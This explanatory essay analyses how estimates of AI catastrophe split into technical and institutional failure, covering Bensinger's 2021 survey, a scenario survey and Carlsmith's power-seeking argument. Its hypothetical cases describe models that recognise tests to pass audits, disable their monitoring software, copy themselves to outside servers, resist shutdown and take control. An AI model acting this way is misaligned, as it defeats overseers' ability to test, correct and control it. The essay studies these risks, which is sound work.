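# Separating technical from institutional failure in estimates of AI catastrophe

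## What are the two kinds of failure, and why try to separate them?

People who estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe usually give a single number. That number combines a judgement about how hard it is to build a very capable AI system that does what its makers intend with a judgement about how carefully companies and governments will build it. Some researchers have tried to separate the two by asking how much of the danger would remain if developers did their work well. A 2021 survey of AI safety researchers came close to asking this directly. Other attempts break the path to catastrophe into steps, or compare estimates made under different assumptions about effort.

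Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend. Developers train modern systems on examples and rewards rather than programming their goals directly, so a system can end up pursuing something other than what they meant to reward. This is a nuisance in a weak system but could be dangerous in a strong one, which might seek power because power is useful for almost any goal. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (2025), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith lists behaviours to worry about, including resisting shutdown, misrepresenting capabilities and seeking unauthorised resources. AI takeover is the extreme case, in which AI systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes. Carlsmith prefers the phrase "loss of control" because "takeover" suggests one coordinated plot, and many systems with different aims could take control from humans without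 a shared plan.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or another permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) reserve "catastrophic" for disasters that affect around a tenth of the world's population but allow an eventual recovery. They also count a permanent totalitarian regime as existential. Such a regime might run on AI that obeys its rulers perfectly, so an estimate of existential catastrophe from AI covers more than AI takeover.

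There are no past AI takeovers from which to calculate a frequency, so any probability of one is subjective. It expresses how strongly a person expects a takeover, given what they know and assume. Someone who says 20% would consider odds of four to one against fair. Such an estimate is informally called "P(doom)". *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts the estimate of the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, 99%, with that of the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, effectively zero. Most AI researchers are closer to LeCun. When Grace and colleagues surveyed the field in 2023, 1,321 researchers answered a question about AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Their median answer was 5% and their mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which suggests that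 a minority gave very high estimates.

Grey and Segerie note that many forecasts give no time frame, that forecasters define "doom" differently, and that the estimates are highly sensitive to assumptions about how hard alignment is and how institutions will respond. A reader who sees only "20%" cannot tell which of these assumptions the figure mostly depends on.

### Technical and institutional failure

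Suppose a company trains a powerful model and holds it back for two years. Outside auditors test it, the staff fix everything the auditors find, and the directors turn down a lucrative early launch. The model passes every test because it has learned to recognise tests, and no method known at the time could have revealed this. After release it permanently takes control of the systems people depend on. This is a technical failure, a catastrophe that happens despite developers' careful effort because the problem was too hard for them.

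At a second company, testers report that a new model keeps disabling the software that monitors it. They know how to retrain it and ask for four months. A rival is about to launch, so the directors release the model that week, and the same disaster follows. Because retraining would have worked, this is an institutional failure. The term means a catastrophe that careful effort would have prevented, but that happens because companies or governments rush, underinvest or ignore warnings.

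A good deal hangs on the retraining. Had it been useless, the directors would have been just as reckless, but the four months would have bought nothing. The split between technical and institutional failure depends on what care would have changed, which is a separate matter from who deserves blame. Under these definitions no catastrophe can be both. (Shares of the risk can overlap if a forecaster asks instead how much of it better science would remove and how much better conduct would remove, because either one might prevent the same catastrophe.)

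Suppose researchers at a third company find a pattern of activity that appears inside a model whenever it handles questions about its own oversight. The pattern may be a sign of scheming or a harmless by-product of the training text, and the researchers can't tell which with the tools they have. Management releases the model, which turns out to have been scheming. This failure could be called technical, because the researchers couldn't interpret the pattern, or institutional, because the company released the model without knowing what the pattern meant. Waiting would have helped only if researchers could have learned to interpret the pattern in the meantime, and it matters whether that would have taken one year or thirty.

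Another essay by Carlsmith, *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025), describes this case better than either label does. It divides a civilisation's ability to cope with dangerous AI into three main factors: safety progress (the ability to build more capable systems safely), risk evaluation (knowing how dangerous a given step would be) and capability restraint (the ability to hold off). Carlsmith compares this to exploring a dark cave where touching patches of slime releases poison gas. Safety progress is a heat-lamp that melts the slime, risk evaluation is a flashlight, and restraint is the ability to stand still until the way is clear. The third company had weak risk evaluation and did not hold off. Better evaluation requires both scientific work and institutions that fund it and act on the results, so a shortfall in evaluation is not wholly a technical or an institutional failure.

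### Residual risk and excess risk

A forecaster's overall probability of catastrophe, P, takes into account how they expect developers to behave. The residual risk, R, is their probability of catastrophe assuming careful effort. The difference, P − R, is the excess risk, which careful effort would remove.

R is a conditional estimate, a probability that assumes something else is true, and forecasters can read the condition in two ways. Governments may be more likely to slow AI down if frightening warning signs have appeared, and those signs may mean that alignment is unusually hard. A forecaster who imagines that world will give a higher R than one who changes only the conduct and keeps the difficulty of alignment the same. The second reading is the useful one for measuring what care would achieve.

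Carlsmith uses "problem profile" for the technical facts that determine how hard alignment is. These facts are fixed by nature, and nobody yet knows what they are. His "competence profile" is the range of problem profiles on which our civilisation would avoid failure, and we have much more control over it. The overall chance of failure is the probability of each possible level of difficulty multiplied by the chance of failing at that level, summed over all levels. P and R use the same probabilities of difficulty but different chances of failing, which are lower if everyone takes care.

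For example, suppose two forecasters, Ada and Ben, are both certain that developers will be careless, and both put P at 40%. Suppose also, for simplicity, that alignment has only three possible levels of difficulty.

| | Safe even if developers are careless | Safe only with careful effort | Unsafe even with careful effort | P | R | P − R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 60% | 5% | 35% | 40% | 35% | 5 points |
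| Ben | 60% | 35% | 5% | 40% | 5% | 35 points |

Ada and Ben would appear to agree in a survey that asked only for P. But Ben thinks good conduct would remove seven-eighths of the danger, so he has good reason to work on regulation, audits and liability law. Ada thinks it would remove only one-eighth. If she is right, the world needs either a scientific breakthrough or a decision not to build the technology. They would also interpret news differently. Ada would learn little about her main worry from a report that a leading company had cut its testing short, but Ben should be very troubled if a well-funded alignment method failed even though competent people had applied it.

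The excess risk, however, depends on more than bad behaviour. If Ben came to think that developers had an even chance of being careful, he would have to put 70% on the middle grade of difficulty to keep an excess of 35 points, because half of 70 is 35. A large gap between P and R can reflect a low opinion of the companies, a belief that alignment is the sort of problem where care matters, or both.

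### How much care counts as careful effort?

R means little unless the forecaster says how much care they are assuming. A modest level of care would be a well-run company that tests thoroughly, listens to its staff and will delay a launch by some months. A national slowdown involves more care, with a government making every developer under its authority wait, perhaps for a year or two, while safety research catches up. A civilisation-wide research programme goes further still, with many countries treating alignment as a shared project and taking as long as they need. The 2021 survey set its standard at about this last level.

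Ada's 35% might be her figure for well-run companies. She might say 30% if there were a two-year national slowdown, and 5% if the whole world worked patiently on the problem for fifty years. Ben also says 5%, but he assumes only decent company management. Two forecasters who report the same R can still disagree widely if they assumed different levels of effort.

Even "a well-run company" could mean one company or all of them. Carlsmith observes that one developer's caution and good judgement do not guarantee another's, and that fear of a rival's gains gives each a reason to take greater risks. Care at a single firm may therefore leave R close to P. Much depends on the alignment tax, which is the extra money or time needed, or the performance lost, in building an aligned system instead of an unaligned one. If the tax is small, ordinary prudence may be enough for every developer to accept it.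 If it is large, the careful firm falls behind its careless competitors, and "careful effort" then has to include an agreement or law that binds them all.

The most careful effort might include never building superintelligent agents, which Carlsmith counts as one way of not failing, although it may mean giving up many of the benefits. If a forecaster assumes that humanity would take this option whenever the danger was too great, and keep to it, R falls to nearly zero however hard alignment is. R is therefore informative about the technical problem only if the forecaster assumes that careful developers eventually build the system.

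### Accident, misuse and structure

The distinction between technical and institutional failure resembles an older one between misuse and accident risks, but serves a different purpose. By the late 2010s, writers on AI commonly used the older distinction. Misuse risks come from people using AI unethically, most clearly with malicious motives, while accident risks come from systems behaving in ways nobody intended. Two scholars of AI governance, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that this division covers only the last step in the chain of causes. They proposed adding a structural perspective, which considers how technology and the incentives around it shape each other. They gave the example of the railway system of 1914, whose interlocking timetables forced generals into fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation. On one reading of the First World War, the railways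 helped to cause it, although they ran just as their builders intended. When a risk is structural, changing one person's behaviour does little to reduce it.

Their AI example is the early 2018 crash in which an Uber self-driving car killed a person. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but that engineers had switched the brake off. The engineers feared that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' vehicles, and felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit.

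Under the older sorting, the crash is an accident with structural causes. If it had been a catastrophe, it would count as an institutional failure, because the remedy was already in the car. The split between technical and institutional failure applies mostly to what the older sorting calls accidents, where an AI system does something its makers did not want, and it divides them by whether care would have helped. It does not cover deliberate misuse. It also leaves out purely structural harms, where no AI system has gone wrong, such as when AI makes a nuclear crisis more likely by exposing hidden missiles.

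Grey and Segerie come closer to the split when they separate accidents, which happen despite good intentions and reasonable safety practices, from indifference, where a company knows of a danger and carries on. One of their examples of indifference is Ford's decision to keep producing the Pinto after discovering that its fuel tank could explode in rear-end collisions. But their distinction still doesn't match the one between technical and institutional failure. Their accidents include a bug at OpenAI that flipped the sign of a reward during an experiment with GPT-2, an early language model, so that training produced the most offensive text possible while the researchers slept. Nobody was indifferent, but the problem was hardly too difficult either, since someone watching the run would probably have stopped it.

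In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), the machine-learning researcher David Krueger objected to both terms. He argued that "accident" makes a disaster sound unforeseeable when it was an obvious risk that people did not take seriously enough, and so excuses those who built and released the system. "They should have known better," he wrote. "Misuse" wrongly suggests a villain. In Krueger's view, almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves, behavior that neither term describes.

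Several safety researchers replied that people blame one another for accidents all the time. Rohin Shah pointed out that the Boeing 737 MAX crashes count as accidents, yet people blame Boeing for them. He thought "structural" was the word that sounded as if no one in particular had done wrong. Steven Byrnes noted that the official inquiry into the Three Mile Island nuclear accident had "accident" in its name and still assigned plenty of blame. The critics seem to be right about the word, at least for engineered products. Krueger granted that Shah had a point but raised a separate worry, that talk of blame can lead people to think developers need only be more careful, when the incentives around them push towards less caution. The same worry applies to the term "institutional failure" if a reader takes it to mean a few bad managers.

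Krueger also claimed that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, though he gave no number. In terms of P and R, his claim suggests a large excess risk, but only if "careful effort" includes the laws and agreements that would change the incentives, since care at one company would not change them.

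## What did the 2021 survey ask, and what do its two numbers mean?

In May 2021, Rob Bensinger sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term risks from AI, and 44 replied. Their answers are the closest thing to a poll on how the risk divides between technical and institutional failure. Bensinger worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group whose staff are unusually pessimistic about alignment. He had been arguing online about Carlsmith's estimate of AI risk, which he thought was too low, and wanted to find out what other researchers believed.

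### The two questions

Both questions were about the chance that the future turns out drastically less valuable than it could have been, which is close to the usual definition of an existential catastrophe. The research question was how likely this is to happen because humanity does not do enough technical AI safety research. The misalignment question was how likely it is to happen because AI systems do not do what the people deploying them wanted or intended. Bensinger had planned to ask only about research, but added the misalignment question after Carl Shulman, another AI risk researcher, suggested a similar one.

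Bensinger's notes set a very high standard for "enough" research. He asked respondents to compare our future with that of a world as similar as possible to ours, except that it makes a huge civilisational effort on technical safety. They could imagine, for example, that scientists had learned to run human brains as software, and that ten thousand top researchers had worked together this way, well managed, for 200 subjective years. (A simulated brain might run much faster than a living one, so two centuries of thinking could fit into a short stretch of calendar time.) The researchers would finish well before anyone built artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that can match people at nearly all intellectual work. The brain technology would somehow change nothing else about the world. Bensinger wanted a comparison with a world where people had done a vast amount of work, not one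 to which God had handed a perfect program.

The research question covers only catastrophes that more research would prevent, so it measures an excess risk, P minus R, with a civilisation-wide research programme as the careful effort. The misalignment question measures P, or at least the part of P that comes from AI systems going against their deployers' intentions. Although neither question is about careful or negligent developers, subtracting the research answer from the misalignment answer should leave R, the risk that would remain after two centuries of work by ten thousand people. Bensinger anticipated a gap of this sort, noting that someone might give a lower answer on research if they thought misalignment would stay dangerous even after a major effort.

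This gap is the survey's closest measure of technical failure, but not a close one. In the earlier example, the careful company's model had learned to recognise tests. Two hundred years of research might well have produced a way to catch it, in which case the disaster belongs under the research question, as one that more effort would have prevented. The reckless company already knew how to retrain its model but released it in a hurry. More research would have done little there unless it had made retraining almost instant, so that disaster falls into the gap. The subtraction therefore classes the careful company's failure as too little effort and the reckless company's as failure despite effort, which is the reverse of how most people would classify them.

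Bensinger's imagined effort is too narrow because it greatly expands research but does not change how AI builders, boards and governments act.

### Who replied, and with what numbers

Bensinger wrote directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI. He reached five other groups through a contact at each: OpenAI itself, DeepMind, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, and Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. No respondents listed DeepMind as an affiliation, and 17 listed no affiliation at all.

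The mean answer was about 30% on the research question and 40% on the misalignment question, and the medians were 20% and 30%. Individual answers to each question ranged from about 2% to 98%, and they differed greatly by respondents' affiliation.

| Respondents who gave single numbers | Research: mean | Research: median | Misalignment: mean | Misalignment: median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (43) | 30% | 20% | 40% | 30% |
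| MIRI (5) | 70% | 80% | 80% | 70% |
| Another stated affiliation (22) | 19% | 10% | 28% | 26% |
| No stated affiliation (16) | 33% | 20% | 45% | 35% |

The five MIRI respondents gave far higher numbers than everyone else, but the difference between the two means is about ten points in every group. If the subtraction is valid, the MIRI respondents thought a giant research effort would remove seven-eighths of the misalignment risk, compared with about two-thirds for people at the other named organisations. At this extreme standard of care, the MIRI respondents are more like Ben than Ada. Five people are too few to support a strong conclusion, but someone can evidently think the danger is very high without believing that the problem is beyond human effort.

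Bensinger also released the individual answers in an anonymised spreadsheet. Of the 44 respondents, 29 put misalignment above research, nine gave the same number for both, and five put research higher. The remaining person gave only ranges, 10–50% for research and 10–90% for misalignment, and called this a "conscientious semi-objection" because their credences kept changing. Of the other 43, 25 gave two answers within five points of each other, and only two put misalignment exactly ten points higher. The twelve people with gaps of 20 points or more account for about four-fifths of the total points by which respondents rated misalignment above research. Because the average gap comes mostly from this minority, it matters a good deal what they had in mind.

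The survey also tested a prediction Bensinger made in 2017. He had guessed that at least 80% of the safety researchers at MIRI, FHI, CHAI, OpenAI and DeepMind would see more than a 10% chance that the field will fail to solve some technical safety problem and that the future will permanently lose much of its value as a result. He considered this reasonably close to the survey's question about research. Of the 19 technical and strategy researchers who named one of those organisations, 11 (58%) answered above 10%. Among the technical researchers, 10 of 15 (67%) did. Bensinger reported that his prediction had failed, attributed this partly to changes in the field since 2017, and said the result also cast some doubt on his original claim.

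The miss looks smaller in the spreadsheet, where five of the eight people who fell short had answered exactly 10%. A threshold of "10% or more" would have brought the figure to 16 of 19, or 84%. The wordings also differ. Someone convinced that alignment is impossible would agree that the field will fail to solve it, but should answer zero to the question about research, since no amount of research would help.

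Bensinger was wary of drawing strong conclusions about the field from 44 people, because their views may have affected whether they replied. Some had followed the online argument and may have anchored on numbers in it, or leaned towards what they knew he believed. He checked whether his colleagues at MIRI had answered more readily than others. They made up about 15% of the people he contacted and 19% of the respondents who named an affiliation, a small difference. Many respondents also distrusted their own figures. One said that a few more hours of thought or a change of mood could easily move their figures by tens of percentage points.

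The survey also did not say how large a loss counts as "drastic". Bensinger later said he would count losing a tenth of the future's value as an existential catastrophe. The philosopher Toby Ord reserves the term for cases where most of humanity's potential is lost. One respondent, who answered 20% to both questions, was unsure whether to count a future that was excellent but could have been far better, and chose an answer between the two readings. This ambiguity probably affects how high the answers are more than the gap between the two questions, because it applies to both.

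### What the gap contains

The five respondents with the widest gaps all left comments. Their answers make up nearly half of the total upward difference, so their reasons matter more than most.

The widest gap is from a respondent who answered 20% on research and 90% on misalignment. They explained that technical research is only one of many things that need a major effort, and that it is necessary but far from sufficient, so their answers don't necessarily mean they thought alignment was close to hopeless. Another respondent, who answered 20% and 50%, gave a similar reason. They said that work on deployment seemed very important and that the question about technical research appeared to exclude it. For these two respondents, much of the gap is risk that other kinds of effort might remove.

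A technical researcher at MIRI answered 26% and 66%, and named three causes for the difference. Researchers might solve alignment, but whoever builds the decisive system might apply the solution badly or not at all, which would be an institutional failure. Alignment might always reduce capability, and this permanent alignment tax, though a technical fact, would lead to disaster through competition. Or the problem might have no solution, which would be technical failure in the plainest sense. The respondent did not say how much of the 40-point difference each cause explains, so even this unusually clear answer gives no figure for technical failure.

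Someone who answered 15% and 50% described a scenario closer to pure technical failure, or perhaps a philosophical version of it. Human preferences might be so incoherent, and so dependent on how people arrive at them, that no robustly good outcome was available. An AI could then only shape people's wishes into something arbitrary and satisfy those. The respondent doubted that this was a central example of what the question meant.

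The last of the five respondents answered 10% and 50%, but thought many of the ways the misalignment question could be true were somewhat vacuous. For example, if a near-ideal future requires advanced AI that does what people want, then a world that never develops advanced AI also falls short. On the narrower reading that the respondent found most plausible, the answer on misalignment dropped to about 15%, which removed most of the gap between the two answers.

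An insoluble problem thus features in two of the five explanations, once as one possibility among three and once with an apology.

Smaller gaps can be easier to interpret. A strategy researcher at FHI gave 10% and 12%, and explained that even if researchers solve the technical problems, the people who build AGI might not do what the research recommends. The two-percentage-point gap is risk from institutional failure, although subtracting one number from the other would class it as risk that remains despite effort.

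A respondent at OpenAI, who answered 15% and 30%, took the same thought further. The answer on research depended on whether the ten thousand researchers build the system themselves or do their 200 years of research and then hand a blueprint to somebody else, who may not follow it. The respondent had assumed the handover, but said that if the researchers did the building, the answer on research would be about the same as on misalignment. On that reading, careful people with enough time would remove essentially all of the misalignment risk, and the 15-point gap measures only the danger of passing the work to others. This is the clearest case in the survey of a forecaster whose R depends on who applies the research.

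Another technical researcher answered 25% and 30%, and thought the two numbers ought to be close for a different reason. The respondent argued that a civilisation that pauses everything for such a project must be very willing to give up competitiveness and efficiency, and that this willingness would remove the vast majority of the risk. This reasoning changes the society as well as the amount of research. Bensinger had said in a note that nothing else about the world should change, but this is harder to imagine when the condition is more extreme. It is hard to picture a reckless civilisation funding two centuries of safety research. The person who answered 20% twice had a similar difficulty, and expected a world with so much technical effort to put far more into governance and ethics as well.

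Some respondents changed the standard of effort, so their answers measured the effects of different research programmes. One MIRI researcher gave 50% and 70% while imagining research that was "much better" than today's but short of an ideal civilisational effort. Another respondent, who gave 60% and 80%, said the answer on research might be higher if "technical" work included philosophy and social science.

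### Why some people put research higher

Five respondents gave a higher answer to the question about research than to the one about misalignment. Nobody should do that if every catastrophe that research could prevent is a case of misalignment, and their comments show how subtracting one answer from the other fails.

Two of them were thinking of dangers other than misalignment. The respondent who gave 73% and 70% put some weight on existential risks from AI that are not alignment problems but do have technical solutions. The one who gave 10% and 5% thought a massive research effort might also fix coordination failures and help with problems such as nuclear war and climate change. For both, the research question covered more risks than the misalignment question, so subtracting the research answer from the misalignment answer gives a negative residual risk, which makes no sense as a probability.

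A technical researcher at CHAI or Berkeley, who answered 68% and 63%, counted under research the chance that some people do enough of it while others don't know, don't care or apply it wrongly. The strategy researcher who answered 10% and 12% had put that possibility in the gap between the two numbers. A builder ignoring a known solution is therefore part of the research number for one respondent and part of the gap for the other.

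The remaining two comments concern the word "intended". One respondent at MIRI, who answered 80% and 70%, asked whether it meant what deployers want now or what they would want after reflection. On the first reading, an AI might carry out their present wishes and still leave the future far worse than it could have been. The other respondent, also at MIRI, answered 98% and 96%. The two-point difference was for unlikely cases in which deployers deliberately salvage a small part of the future's value, and so get what they intended but lose most of what full alignment would have brought. This respondent also saw a large chance that deployers simply won't care what happens, but counted the resulting disaster as unintended because some part of the deployers' minds would have expected something other than instant death. Without that allowance, the misalignment answer would have been closer to 85%,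 so about 11 points depended on how to classify indifference, which is clearly an institutional cause.

A researcher at FHI had a related worry. They answered 48% and 56%, assuming Bensinger meant AI doing things that are bad for the future as a whole. If they had taken his words literally, their second answer would have been 38%, because deployers can have bad intentions and the world might benefit from an AI that disregarded those intentions. The second answer would then have been ten points below the first instead of eight points above it.

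Most of these complications get left out when people cite the numbers. A reviewer for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of safety research, asked readers not to link to the survey with the claim that experts predict a 30% chance of doom. But the campaign group PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values* includes a mean from the 44 researchers as a single entry, alongside the personal estimates of people such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. Readers of that list cannot tell that the survey asked two questions, or that both were about particular causes.

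*AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the companion website to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, objects to single numbers of this kind. It recommends giving several probabilities, each assuming a different response from society, which would let a reader distinguish an Ada from a Ben. Bensinger's two questions go a little way towards this. To do it fully, he would have needed a third question, about a world in which developers and governments also behave well.

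### A survey of scenarios

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, polled many of the same organisations as Bensinger, nine months earlier. They contacted 135 safety and governance researchers in August 2020 and received 75 replies. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and then to say how likely each of five scenarios was to have occurred. In the first, a single hostile system quickly becomes able to dominate the world. In the second, training accidentally produces many systems that seek influence, and they fail catastrophically once they are capable enough. In the third, AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people really care about, so humans gradually lose influence over the future. The other two were deliberate misuse of AI and a war made worse by AI.

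The median answer was between 10% and 12.5% for each of these, and 20% for "other scenarios". Respondents disagreed a lot despite the similar medians, and for every scenario at least one person gave 70% or more. They also had little confidence in their answers, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

This gives a sense of how much the misalignment question in Bensinger's survey leaves out. The median respondent gave the three scenarios about misaligned AI a combined 50%. Up to half of the danger these researchers saw may therefore come from war, misuse and other causes that have little to do with whether an AI system does what its deployers intend.

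However, the scenarios cannot separate technical from institutional failure, because they describe what happens but not why nobody prevented it. A hostile system might dominate the world because no one could have aligned it, or because its makers skipped a test. The definition of an AI catastrophe doesn't separate them either, because Clarke and colleagues included any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. Even a catastrophe from an insoluble alignment problem qualifies, since humanity could have avoided it by never building the system. The researchers confirmed that the definition also covers a nuclear war that an aligned AGI would have prevented had anyone built it in time, though they were unsure whether respondents had read it that way.

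Clarke later described this kind of problem in *Lessons learned running the Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021). When a survey relies on vague concepts, people can answer different questions without the organisers noticing, and the organisers then average the results as if everyone had answered the same one. This happened to Clarke's team even though they had talked through the questions with about ten testers beforehand. He advised asking more open questions or considering interviews. Bensinger's optional comment box served some of the same purpose. Without it, the respondent who answered 20% and 90% would seem to have despaired of solving alignment.

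Clarke's team also asked for the overall probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI. Scott Alexander's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* (2021) gives the median as about 10%, with individual answers from 0.1% to 100%. That median is well below Bensinger's 30% for misalignment alone, even though Clarke's question also covered war and misuse. Part of the difference may come from who replied. Only one of the 43 people who told Clarke's team their affiliation worked at MIRI, compared with five of 27 in Bensinger's survey. But people at the other named organisations still gave Bensinger a median of 26%. Bensinger also pointed to the format. Clarke's team offered fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem more normal. Nobody has fully explained the difference, which is at least as large as the gap between Bensinger's own two medians.

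Clarke's team also asked for the probability of catastrophe if AI safety and governance received no further money or work from people aligned with longtermism, effective altruism or rationality, three overlapping movements that take such risks unusually seriously. The median rose from 10% to 25%, and the mean from 23% to 32%. This question varies the level of effort, but only below what the respondents expected, so it gives no value for R. It also required respondents to estimate how much good their own circle was doing, which few people judge neutrally.

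## Which of Carlsmith's premises concern difficulty, and which concern conduct?

Carlsmith made the estimate that Bensinger thought too low in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written while he worked at Open Philanthropy. He broke one path to catastrophe into six premises, gave each a probability assuming the earlier ones are true, and multiplied the six to get the probability of the whole chain. Three of the premises concern neither the difficulty of alignment nor how people behave, and the other three mix the two, so a reader can't sort the premises into those two groups to see which contributes more.

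The labels below are close to those in Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a critique of the argument.

| Premise | What it claims, if the earlier premises hold | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | By 2070, people can build APS systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
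| Difficulty | Systems that won't seek power against their designers' intentions are much harder to build than systems that will, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Power-seeking | Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| Disempowerment | This grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
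| Catastrophe | That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%, and said he would add a percentage point or two for AI takeovers that don't fit every premise. Using low and high values for the premises, he got totals from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he added a note raising the total to more than 10%. The note has no new figures for the individual premises, so readers can't tell whether he had come to think that alignment was harder, that developers were less careful or that the technology was closer.

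### APS systems and practical alignment

APS stands for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". An APS system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans to pursue objectives, using a model of the world good enough to represent the consequences of gaining or keeping power over people. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, plans in this sense but lacks strategic awareness because its model covers only the Go board.

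Carlsmith calls behaviour misaligned if the designers did not intend it and it comes from the system's objectives. He compares it to an employee stealing from the company, as opposed to giving a bad presentation. A system is fully aligned if it would not misbehave like this on any physically possible input, and practically aligned if it does not do so on the inputs it will actually receive. The premises use the practical standard, and apply it only to power-seeking. If a flawed objective leads a system to send electricity to one town and neglect another, that is misalignment, but it threatens humanity only if the system also seeks power, for example by resisting its operators when they try to remove it from the grid.

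This definition already depends partly on conduct. Developers can make a system practically aligned by giving it good objectives, by keeping it away from situations where bad objectives would lead it to seek power, or both. Suppose a model would copy itself to outside servers if it ever had internet access. It is practically aligned in a sealed laboratory but becomes practically misaligned if a customer connects it to the internet, even though the model itself has not changed. The difficulty of practical alignment therefore depends on how people will use the system. Carlsmith expected full alignment to be very difficult, but was much less sure how difficult practical alignment would be.

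### Possibility, incentives and catastrophe

The possibility premise is a forecast about technology, and it concerns neither how hard alignment is nor how carefully people act. Carlsmith encouraged readers to substitute their own number. A reader certain that the systems it describes will be feasible would put it at 100%, which raises the overall probability of catastrophe to about 8%. Treating the incentives premise as certain too raises it to about 10%.

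The incentives premise is mostly about whether planning and strategic awareness are useful, rather than about greed or haste. Carlsmith thought that many tasks people want to automate, such as running a company or a series of experiments, would require these abilities or benefit greatly from them. He gave less weight to the possibility that the cheapest way to build capable systems will produce APS systems, or that planning will emerge in sophisticated systems whether or not anyone wants it. He counts both as incentives. If people will pay for tables and the only affordable wood is flammable, he says, there are incentives to make flammable tables, even if every customer would prefer a fireproof one.

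The 20% chance that the premise is false also mostly concerns usefulness. People have often assumed that a machine would need the same abilities as a human to do a task, and Carlsmith thought this kind of assumption had a poor record. A group of narrow systems might do most of the work without planning strategically, either individually or together.

Strong incentives to build APS systems do not imply negligence, since the prospect of curing cancer gives a careful company as much reason to build one as a careless company. The incentives would also remain if governments banned such systems and enforced the ban. The later premise about power-seeking would then be false, because there would be no deployed systems to seek power. In Carlsmith's argument, the most extreme form of restraint therefore falls under a premise that seems to be about how AI systems behave.

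The catastrophe premise is mainly a value judgement. Thorstad notes that someone could reject it because, for example, they think humanity's replacements might be wiser than we are. Rejecting it would lower the estimate even if alignment were just as hard and people worked just as carefully.

### The difficulty premise

This premise looks most like a measure of technical difficulty, and much of the reasoning behind it is technical. Developers often train systems on a proxy that usually, but not always, matches what they want. One AI system was rewarded for hitting green blocks along a boat-race course, and it learned to drive in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly. Even a perfect reward may produce the wrong objective. A system trained to leave mazes whose exits all have green arrows might learn to look for green arrows instead of exits.

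Testing is also difficult, because a system may behave differently if it can tell it is being tested. Carlsmith cites an experiment by the computer scientist Charles Ofria, who wanted to stop simulated organisms from replicating too fast. He measured each mutant in an isolated test environment and deleted any that replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop replicating during it. When he randomised the test conditions, they evolved to replicate faster only some of the time, so some passed the test.

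One of Carlsmith's premises is that aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy, and whether a system looks attractive depends on who is judging it. Suppose a reliably aligned system costs ten times as much as one that merely passes ordinary tests. The premise is true if customers and regulators are satisfied with those tests, because the cheaper system is then attractive. If they insist on evidence that its developer cannot provide, nobody will want to deploy it and the premise is false, even though the engineering is just as hard.

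The premise can also be false when alignment is very hard. Carlsmith argues that if nobody can give house-cleaning robots the right objectives, we should expect companies to struggle to sell them, rather than expect lots of robots to kill people's cats. The worrying systems are those that behave well enough to be useful and fail later. Someone could therefore give this premise a low probability because they think alignment is easy, because they think failures will be obvious, or because they trust deployers to be demanding.

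Carlsmith's reasons for choosing 40% concern both technical difficulty and conduct. He thought that training strongly against visible power-seeking might help a lot, that ordinary testing would expose many problems unless systems actively deceived their testers, and that regulation, liability and fear of personal harm would discourage people from deploying doubtful systems. But he also expected some decision-makers to misjudge how well they could control a profitable system, and others to accept the danger because of competition. He didn't say how much each reason contributed, so we can't treat the 40% as his estimate of technical difficulty.

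This premise and the next both rest on the technical assumption that systems with flawed objectives will tend to seek power, because power helps with almost any objective. Thorstad questions this assumption, which philosophers call instrumental convergence. He points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Similarly, an AI system might find power useful without wanting enough of it to disempower humanity. If he is right, both premises are less probable, however badly developers behave.

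Some of Thorstad's evidence is weaker than his argument. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the search for a cancer cure, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. But a system can understand what people want without having that as its objective, as Carlsmith had pointed out, and a deceptive model would presumably give the same answer. Thorstad is more persuasive when he argues that small errors in a system's goals do not show that it would accept humanity's disempowerment. Carlsmith himself named this part of the argument as one of the places where his concepts were most likely to mislead.

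### The decision to deploy

The power-seeking premise requires somebody to release a misaligned system, or at least to let one gain influence outside the laboratory. Carlsmith divides this decision into what people believe about the system and what they expect to gain or lose by deploying it. Careful people can be wrong about the system, like the company in the earlier example whose model passed every audit. A disaster caused by that model would make the premise true, as would one caused by a reckless launch.

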